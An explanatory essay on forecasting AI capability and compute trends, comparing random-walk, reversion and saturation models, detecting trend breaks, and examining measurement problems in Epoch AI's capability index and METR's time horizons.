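# Persistence and mean reversion in AI capability and compute trends, and how to detect a change of trend

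## The question: does fast growth continue, slow down or level off?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often plot the capability of the strongest recent systems against release date, see that the points lie close to a straight line, and extend the line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for frontier models, meaning those that set a new record when they appeared. Their capability had been rising by 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, so extending the line three years, to October 2028, adds about 1.65 units. The paper notes that the forecast could be wrong if some driver of the trend weakens, if AI systems speed up AI research, or if the trend has already changed.

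Whether to extend a trend line depends on the process that produced the data. A measure of capability or compute may keep growing at its usual pace from its current level, drop back to an older trend line, keep its gains but slow to an older pace, or level off under a ceiling. A few years of data can look much the same in all four cases, but the forecasts differ greatly.

### Three series and their scales

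*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public datasets on AI, lists a small image-recognition network from May 2010 that took $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

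The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is meant to measure general capability on a single scale. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, stop being informative once the best models score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 of them, so that old and new models can be compared even if no single test suits both. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, which was still the highest score in September.

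The *time horizon* is a measure from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, a 2023 model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. These figures measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

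Training compute rose by more than twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from the network of 2010 to Grok 4. On an ordinary axis that included Grok 4, nearly every earlier model would look close to zero. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and a quantity that grows by the same factor each year appears as a straight line. Fivefold annual growth, for example, is a rise of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Analysts plot the time horizon in the same way. The ECI needs no logarithm because its scale is already somewhat like a logarithmic one. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. In the formulas below, $y_t$ is the plotted value in year $t$, which is either the logarithm of compute or of the time horizon, or the ECI score itself.

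A bend in a trend line on a logarithmic chart is easy to misread. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips manufacturers sell each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The line became flatter, but the industry still adds far more computing power each year than the year before. Equal steps up the axis are also not equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian find that moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

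### Four models of growth

The first model to consider is the *random walk with drift*:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, the average rise per year, and $n_t$ is a random shock that averages zero. Each shock changes the level permanently, so after a surprisingly good year the model predicts average growth from the new, higher level. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied the model to the costs of 53 technologies, making each forecast from earlier data only. They argue that it forecasts better on average than a fixed trend line, especially over short periods.

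The fixed trend line is itself a model, and it amounts to *level reversion*:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

The shock $e_t$ affects only its own year. Statisticians call such a series trend-stationary. After a surprisingly good year, the model predicts a weak one, because the series returns to its trend line. Anyone who forecasts by extending an ordinary regression line is using this model, perhaps without meaning to. Farmer and Lafond observe that most earlier work on Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, forecast this way.

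*Rate reversion* concerns growth itself. Write $g_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$ for the growth in year $t$ and $\bar g$ for its long-run rate. Then

$$g_t = \bar g + \varphi\,(g_{t-1} - \bar g) + n_t$$

with $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. After a surprisingly good year, the model predicts further growth above the long-run rate, by a margin that shrinks each year, and the series keeps all the ground it has gained. If $\varphi$ is zero the margin vanishes at once, and the formula becomes the random walk with drift.

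For training compute, the usual version is more abrupt, with fast growth lasting until some unknown *reversion date* and then giving way to a slower rate. A 2022 projection by Epoch AI used this idea, because spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Compute had been doubling about every 6 months since the rise of deep learning, compared with about every 20 months before it, and the projection's three scenarios continued the fast pace for another 8, 12 or 18 years. Other constraints are nearer. Training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027, since they have been getting longer by about 1.4 times a year. Leading developers have also been increasing their share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI points out that once that share is large, their growth depends more directly on total chip production.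 Developers could respond to the limit on run length by training on more chips at once, so neither constraint determines the reversion date.

In *saturation*, growth slows towards zero under a ceiling. The standard curve is the logistic, an S-shape also known as a sigmoid:

$$y_t = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-m)}}$$

$K$ is the ceiling, $r$ sets the steepness, and $m$ is the date of the inflection point, where the curve begins to flatten. After a surprisingly good year, the model predicts slower growth if the curve is already past that point, because less room remains below the ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay of May 2026, agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, as an epidemic does, but objects that people repeat this as a slogan instead of arguing about when it will happen.

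Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, without taking logarithms, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. They offered this as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential, not as a firm forecast. Later results fit it poorly. A logistic curve is at half its final height at the inflection point, and GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling of about five hours at most. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart, with a notice that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which would have been unnecessary if horizons had a five-hour ceiling. METR's general objection to such fits is that early data barely constrain the ceiling, so small changes in the points can move it enormously.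 This objection counts more against the particular date than against the possibility of a ceiling.

### What "mean reversion" leaves open

People use "mean reversion" for both level reversion and rate reversion, but a forecaster can't infer from level reversion whether growth will slow permanently. Because the trend line itself keeps rising, a series above it can return to the line after one weak year and then continue growing at its old pace.

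Forecasts for the ECI depend heavily on whether "reversion" refers to a trend's rate or its level, and on which trend is meant. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the index has risen by 14 points a year among record-setting reasoning models, against 6 a year among earlier, non-reasoning ones. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2026 expects "reversion to the old trend". If that means the old rate, the frontier rises from its current 162.5 points by 6 a year instead of 14. If it means the old level, the frontier has to rejoin the non-reasoning line, which would have reached only about 144 by June 2026. A record cannot fall, so progress would have to stop for roughly three years while the line caught up. If the forecaster instead means the newer line, which climbs 14 points a year, there is no lasting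 slowdown.

### Jumps and changes of slope

A *break* is a lasting change in the process behind a series. It can be a jump, which moves the level once without changing the growth rate, or a change of slope, which alters the growth rate from then on. The ECI apparently had both at once. On 12 September 2024, the line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at about 132.6. That gap of 4.7 points is the jump, equal to about nine months of growth at the older rate. By late February 2025, the change of slope had widened the gap to 8.3 points. The *slope ratio*, the growth rate after a suspected break divided by the rate before it, is a little over 2.

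Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the best forecasts came from fitting a separate line for reasoning models, which showed a jump and a rise roughly two to three times as fast as the earlier trend. On the fourth, an index of unusual programming problems that allow only five attempts, one straight line for the whole period did best. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and models can be trained directly to get them right, so the acceleration may not extend to AI capabilities in general.

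What counts as a break also depends on the model. In a random walk, a jump is just a large shock, and the forecast adjusts to it without special treatment. Under level reversion, the same jump shifts the whole trend line, and a forecaster who misses the shift will keep wrongly predicting a fall. A change of slope makes the forecasts from both models wrong.

### One good year, worked through

An invented index starts at 100 and gains 15 points a year for three years, reaching 145. In the fourth year it gains 25 and ends at 170, ten points above its old trend line. The table gives forecasts for the next three years, assuming no new shocks and a known long-run rate of 15 points a year. Under rate reversion, half of the excess growth carries over to the next year ($\varphi = 0.5$). Under saturation, the ceiling is 200 and the index closes half of the remaining distance each year, roughly as a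 logistic curve does near its top. The last row assumes that the fourth year began a new trend of 25 points a year.

| Model | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 185 | 200 | 215 |
| Level reversion | 175 | 190 | 205 |
| Rate reversion | 190 | 207.5 | 223.8 |
| Saturation | 185 | 192.5 | 196.3 |
| Lasting change of slope | 195 | 220 | 245 |

Rate reversion gives a higher forecast here than the random walk because some of the extra growth carries over, so reversion is not always the pessimistic option. Saturation and the random walk both predict 185 in year 5, so observing that value would not help tell which was right. The random walk forecast also depends on the assumed drift of 15 points. A forecaster who estimated the drift from all four years would use 17.5 points instead and forecast 222.5 in year 7, almost the same as rate reversion.

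A *reversal* here means that growth slows from a fast rate, not that models get worse. A test for a change of slope can detect an acceleration as readily as a slowdown. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024.

### Why five years differ from one

One year ahead, the choice of forecasting model often makes less difference than ordinary noise. If the ECI grows by 14 points a year instead of 6, it is 8 points higher after a year. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new record model at the start of 2027 is wider than that, running from about 166 to 176. After five years, the same difference in growth adds up to 40 points. In the invented index, the five forecasts lie within 20 points of one another in year 5 but are spread over about 96 points by year 9.

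The models also imply different amounts of uncertainty. Under level reversion, next year's shock is gone by the year after, so a forecaster who knew the trend line exactly could be about as sure of the fifth year as of the first. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, and Farmer and Lafond stress that errors grow the further ahead one forecasts, even when the forecaster knows the drift perfectly.

For compute, the gap between the two forecasts multiplies over time. Doubling every 6 months means fourfold growth in a year, and doubling every 20 months means about 1.5-fold, so the forecasts differ by a factor of 2.6 after one year. After five years, compute has grown about a thousandfold in one case and eightfold in the other, and the forecasts differ by a factor of 128. In the Epoch AI projection that did not fix the reversion date, the range for the largest training run spans less than one order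 of magnitude in 2025, nearly three in 2030 and more than five in 2040.

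## How the series are measured, and where they mislead

Training compute has a physical unit, and the main problem is that outsiders usually have to estimate how much a developer used. The ECI and the time horizon each come from a statistical model fitted to test results, and several kinds of error in such a model look just like a change of trend.

### One scale from many benchmarks

On a single benchmark, scores stay near zero for weak models, climb with capability and flatten out near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this with the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

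$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores respond to capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores alone. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The program starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common still end up on one scale because other models'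 scores link their benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

The scores don't fully determine the scale. Predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are halved and every slope is doubled. The researchers therefore set the scale arbitrarily, by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public ECI instead sets its scale by fixing the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points. That gap is 0.84 units in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

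To relate capability units to time horizons, the researchers took the models that METR had also tested. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of these models and used the rest as a check. In this fit, capability accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizon ($R^2$ = 0.85). The median $R^2$ for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. By this conversion, the frontier's growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year, which means it doubles about every four months. The paper's 95% interval for the growth rate, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.4 to 5 months.

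A single index number hides differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A developer's place on the index therefore depends partly on which benchmarks it includes. The fit also tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models score well on them yet. Old benchmarks can have a lower ceiling than the formula assumes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Once models reach that level, further gains don't show up on the test.

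### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's formula is the same curve, with human working time in the place of difficulty. Its suite, as Nguyen and Fithian describe it, has 228 tasks in 79 families. People typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable measurement and relies on an expert's figure. An AI agent then makes six independent runs at each task, and METR fits

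$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people time $t$. Each agent has its own $a$ and $b$. The chance is 50% when $\log_2 t = a/b$, so the time horizon is $2^{a/b}$. Only afterwards do release dates come in, when METR draws a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons.

The time a task takes a human expert is a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs of the same task therefore add less information than the same number of independent runs would. In 83% of the sets of runs by one AI at one task, the runs all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this share would be about 60% if runs were independent.

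METR calculates the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. If an agent gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent has not got worse at any task (METR, 2026).

### When the tasks run out

To measure an agent, METR needs both tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, and by early 2026 tasks that agents couldn't do had become scarce. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved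 the estimate, which Becker remembered as 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

Uncertainty in the horizon estimates makes a change of slope hard to measure. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 5.1 doublings in 29 months. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 it doubled another 2.4 times in six months, so the second slope is about 2.3 times the first. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, the ratio is 1.15, and if it was at the top, the ratio is 4.6. This range doesn't include the error in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 estimates.

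Saturation also makes the newest points the most sensitive to mistakes. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fit from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less (METR, 2026), so the error had made the trend look a little steeper than it was. Developers could also steepen the trend on purpose. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most in late 2025, drawn from a pool that is publicly described, and argues that a developer could raise its score by training on cybersecurity contests.

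Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays at least \$50 an hour, so a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least \$8,000, and METR would have to find a programmer who was free for a month. METR nevertheless published an extended version of the measure on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, with estimated human times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's main result, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

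A new suite solves one problem but creates another, because a different pool of tasks defines a different quantity. When METR (2026) last changed its suite, in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, leaving out some that were no longer available and others too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. *METR Time Horizons* used that revision to estimate growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the November figure. The fast pace therefore held up when METR extended the suite, which makes it less likely that the pace was an accident of the few long tasks in the old one.

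The measured growth may still be specific to tasks with checkable answers. In one of the new tests, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. If later versions of the tests include a larger share of such tasks, measured growth could slow even if models keep improving at the same rate.

### Equal multiples of human time, unequal difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve that has to rise but can do so at a varying rate, and used the same curve for all 26 AIs. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rises about as METR assumes. On task families held out of the fit, their model predicted results better than a version of METR's formula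 that gives every AI the same $b$.

In the flat range, a small improvement in a model lengthens its horizon a lot. If capability rose steadily, the horizon would grow at its usual rate up to 2 minutes, much faster from 2 to 30 minutes, and then at its usual rate again. An analyst who saw only part of this series would report an acceleration at the start of the fast stage or a slowdown at its end. Frontier models crossed this range after GPT-4, and OpenAI's o1 had reached about 40 minutes by December 2024.

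The flat stretch explains little of the 2024 acceleration in METR's published horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. METR drew a straight line through the flat stretch, so its chart is closer to a chart of ability than to one of true time horizons. The leap that correctly estimated horizons would show is therefore mostly missing from the published ones. The flat stretch also can't account for growth after the frontier left it, and horizons have since gone from 40 minutes to about a working week.

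A good overall fit can hide such a stretch. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a straight line to difficulty and log human time on METR's tasks and got an $R^2$ of 0.81. That doesn't show that METR's assumption holds throughout, because a line can fit that well over the whole range from seconds to days and still be wrong over a fifteenfold range of times in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may bring new flat or steep stretches, and METR has since added longer tasks. A sudden bend in its chart beyond 30 hours would therefore be suspect until someone had repeated the spline analysis on the new suite.

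### Errors in the human times

METR treats its figure for how long each task takes a human as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) drops that assumption and accounts for the small number of human attempts, the attempts that failed, and the tasks whose times METR estimated. Including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful attempts alone understate the length of a task that some people fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

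If all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too short by that factor, and on a logarithmic axis the whole line shifts down without changing slope. The slope changes only if the factor varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which the public data can't rule out. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. For example, if every tenfold rise in recorded time were really a fifteenfold rise, the true doubling time would be about 15% shorter.

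For forecasting, METR's doubling time is much more reliable than any single time horizon, but predicting when AI will reach month-long tasks requires both.

### What a record series leaves out

A frontier series consists only of records, so it can't fall. If no new model beat the record for a year, the chart would show no new points, and a line fitted to the existing ones would keep its old slope. Detecting a slowdown therefore requires counting the time since the last record as data.

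Record scores also tend to be lucky measurements. If a tester measures ten equally capable models with independent errors, the highest result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. With two models, the excess is about 0.6. A constant excess would raise the trend line without changing its slope, but the excess grows when there are more contenders or when measurements get noisier, as METR's did when its task suite neared saturation. This growth looks like acceleration. Good models then fail to beat the lucky score for months, which is hard to distinguish on a chart from level reversion, even though the underlying capability never left its path. Contenders are often close enough for luck to matter. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, the ten best models are within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress.

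The dates can also mislead, because analysts date a model by its release, and its developer may have had it for months by then. If capability rises by 14 ECI points a year and the leading developer holds back its next model for six months, the public record stays flat and then jumps by 7 points, with no change in the pace of research. METR's series has further gaps because METR does not have time to test every model. It last added a model to the list for its earlier suite in May 2026. That list has no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and METR asks readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models.

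The choice of models can change the kind of break a chart shows, even when the scores are the same. METR used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, in November 2026 to examine whether progress at the company had accelerated. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from the public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding unreleased models made that reading untenable and raised the estimated ratio of the later slope to the earlier one from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with only public models, with only the largest model of each period and with only the Opus family, and favoured a combination of a substantial jump and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

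### Capability has no natural unit

Even without these errors, a rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI might not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. The benchmark scores show which models do better, but the distance between models on the index also depends on the formula, which treats an increase from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to one from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

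The time horizon is measured in fixed units of time, but an analyst still has to choose between hours and doublings, and the speed-up after GPT-5 depends heavily on that choice. Here are the same three horizons (4 minutes, 2 hours 17 minutes, 12 hours) on three scales, the last being the logarithm of the number of doublings above one minute.

| Scale | GPT-4 to GPT-5, per month | GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, per month | Slope ratio |
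|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 4.6 | 97 | 21 |
| Doublings | 0.18 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Logarithm of doublings | 0.063 | 0.070 | 1.1 |

The usual argument for measuring progress in doublings is that it makes the long-run trend a straight line. That is a good reason for forecasters to use doublings, but it can't show that each one is an equal gain in capability.

The hours also mean something different outside the test suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared horizons inferred from capability indices with success rates on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider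 may be up to ten times faster. A constant ratio would not change the growth rate, as in the robustness check. The more serious finding is that the OpenAI horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend implies. Four months is a short period, but the slower growth suggests that a doubling on METR's suite corresponds to less than a doubling in practical work.

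Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. For example, GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, and the frontier took 29 months to get from one to the other. Rankings also stay fairly stable when the formula changes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's curve and a quite different one, in which success decays exponentially with human time, to a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

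Moving a scale's zero point or changing its unit doesn't affect the ratio of two slopes, so the ratio is the same in Epoch AI's ECI points as in the paper's original units. Stretching one part of the scale more than another generally does change the ratio. It can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. It can also remove a ceiling, so a benchmark score that levels off just below 100% may correspond to a capability that keeps rising without limit.

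Sudden breaks in a trend depend less on the choice of scale. If $y$ is the old scale and $h(y)$ a smooth new one, the rate of growth on the new scale is $h'(y)$ times the rate on the old. Since $y$ is the same immediately before and after a change of slope, $h'(y)$ cancels, and the ratio of the slopes at that moment is the same on both scales. A smooth change of scale therefore can't create or remove a sharp bend, or turn a steady rise into a jump. But in a dozen noisy records, a sharp bend and a gentle curve look much alike, and analysts estimate each slope over a year or more, long enough for the spacing of the scale to affect the ratio. Epoch AI's estimate that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 is therefore stronger evidence that something changed around that time than it is that AI has improved exactly 1.9 times as fast since.

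## The random walk with drift and its forecast errors

Whatever scale an analyst chooses, a random-walk forecast needs only two numbers from the data, the latest value and the drift. Applying the formula $y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$ over and over for $h$ years gives

$$y_{t+h} = y_t + \mu h + (n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+h})$$

Future shocks average zero, so the best forecast is the latest value plus the estimated drift times the horizon, $y_t + \hat\mu h$. Subtracting this forecast from the outcome leaves the error:

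$$\text{error} = h(\mu - \hat\mu) + (n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+h})$$

Suppose the yearly shocks are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$. Variances of independent quantities add, so $h$ years of future shocks have variance $\sigma^2 h$. The estimated drift is the average of the yearly changes over $T$ years of data, which gives it a variance of $\sigma^2/T$. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by $h$, and therefore multiplies its variance by $h^2$. Past shocks cause the mistake in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent, and the total is

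$$\sigma^2 h + \frac{\sigma^2 h^2}{T} = \sigma^2 h\left(1 + \frac{h}{T}\right)$$

Good and bad years partly cancel, so the typical error from future shocks grows only with the square root of the horizon. The forecast repeats any mistake in the estimated drift every year, so the error from that mistake grows in proportion to the horizon. The two contributions are equal when the horizon $h$ equals the number of years of data $T$, and drift uncertainty is larger at longer horizons. In a ten-year forecast based on three years of data, most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the drift estimate.

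### An example with assumed numbers

This example assumes an index with an estimated drift of 15 points a year, shocks with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 3.5 years of data. Over three years the forecast is a rise of 45 points. The error variance is $25 \times 3 \times (1 + 3/3.5)$, or about 139, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is 11.8 points. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, a 95% range extends about two standard deviations either side of the forecast, from 22 to 68 points.

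| Years ahead | Forecast rise | Error from future shocks | Error from the drift estimate | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 45 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 75 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 150 | 15.8 | 26.7 | 31.1 |

The errors in the table don't simply add up because they are standard deviations, which combine through their squares. Having 14 years of data instead of 3.5 would reduce the three-year error from 11.8 to 9.5, but no amount of data could bring it below 8.7.

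The example also takes $\sigma$ as known. Farmer and Lafond calculate that estimating it from the same few yearly changes multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated variance, by $(T-1)/(T-3)$. This factor is 2 with five yearly changes and infinite with three. Quarterly data would give more changes from which to estimate $\sigma$, but measurement error, which is considerable for AI benchmarks, makes up a larger share of each change over a shorter interval.

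### Only the end points determine the drift

The average of the yearly changes is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{(y_1 - y_0) + (y_2 - y_1) + \dots + (y_T - y_{T-1})}{T} = \frac{y_T - y_0}{T}$$

When the changes are summed to estimate the drift, every value between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. An index that climbs from 100 to 152.5 in three and a half years has an estimated drift of 15 points a year, whether it rose smoothly or stayed flat for three years and then jumped. The values in between affect only the estimate of $\sigma$.

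Only a longer span of time makes the drift estimate more certain, so testing fifty models instead of ten over the same 3.5 years doesn't help. Measurement error in the first or last record also matters a great deal. If the newest record is 3 points too high, the forecast starts 3 points too high and the estimated drift is too high by 0.86 points a year. After three years, the forecast is 5.6 points too high. Record scores tend to be lucky ones, so this error is more likely to be upward than downward. Averaging several leading models at each end would reduce it.

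### Why the band around a regression line is too narrow

A regression line uses all the points, and its slope is a reasonable estimate of the drift even when the series is a random walk. With many evenly spaced points, the slope's variance is only about 20% larger than that of the end-point estimate. The usual error band is much less reliable, because its formula assumes that each point departs from the line independently of its neighbours.

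In a random walk, a point above the line usually has neighbours above it too, because they share most of the same past shocks, but the formula treats each point as independent evidence. The fitted line also follows part of the random movement in the series, which makes the points look closer to a trend than they are. Finally, the formula allows for only one new deviation from the line at the forecast date, although the shocks of every year until then will have accumulated.

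In the assumed example, an analyst who fitted a line to 15 quarterly readings would typically find them scattered around it by about 2.7 points. The standard formula would then give a three-year forecast error of 4.1 points, about a third of the true 11.8. With 43 monthly readings from the same period, the formula would give 3.1. The analyst would be more confident, even though the extra readings add little information about where the index is heading.

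*Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, compares a fixed trend line with a model with permanent shocks, using the number of international visitors to Australia each year from 1980 to 2010. Both models estimate growth of 0.17 million visitors a year, but the standard error of that estimate is 0.009 million with the fixed line and 0.039 million with permanent shocks. The difference is this large even though the fixed-line model, unlike an ordinary regression, allows for shocks that take several years to fade. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos consider the wider forecast intervals from the permanent-shock model safer, especially for long forecasts, because growth may not continue at its historical average.

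Regression bands widen with distance if the analyst allows for uncertainty in the slope. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, found that when forecasters have to estimate the parameters, forecast variance eventually grows with the square of the horizon, both under level reversion and in a random walk. The narrower regression band is correct if shocks fade, but if they persist, it starts far too narrow. In the quarterly example, it widens to about 8 points after ten years, when the true figure is 31.

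A series with persistent shocks rarely crosses its own trend line. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a university teaching note, plots 100 simulated observations of a series with temporary shocks and 100 of a random walk, with the same slope and the same size of shock. The series with temporary shocks crosses the line often, while the random walk stays on one side for long stretches. A chart of a dozen frontier models may have too few crossings to tell which kind of series it shows.

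AI forecasters often use regression lines. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) fitted a straight line to frontier models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and converted the ratings into benchmark scores. It forecast that AI with the best available agent software would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a bootstrapped 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. An ordinary bootstrap measures uncertainty about the line by refitting it to random resamples of the data, but it leaves out future shocks and treats each model as independent evidence. If shocks to AI progress persist, the resulting range is too narrow.

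### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond's study is the main evidence that the error formula works for technology. They began with cost or price records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount. The remaining 53 include transistors, DNA sequencing, solar panels, polystyrene, milk and Japanese beer. For each technology, they took every run of six consecutive years, estimated the drift and $\sigma$ from the five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, and forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 hindcasts, which are forecasts of years whose outcomes are already known. They divided each error by the series' estimated $\sigma$ so that they could pool errors from fast, erratic technologies with those from slow, steady ones.

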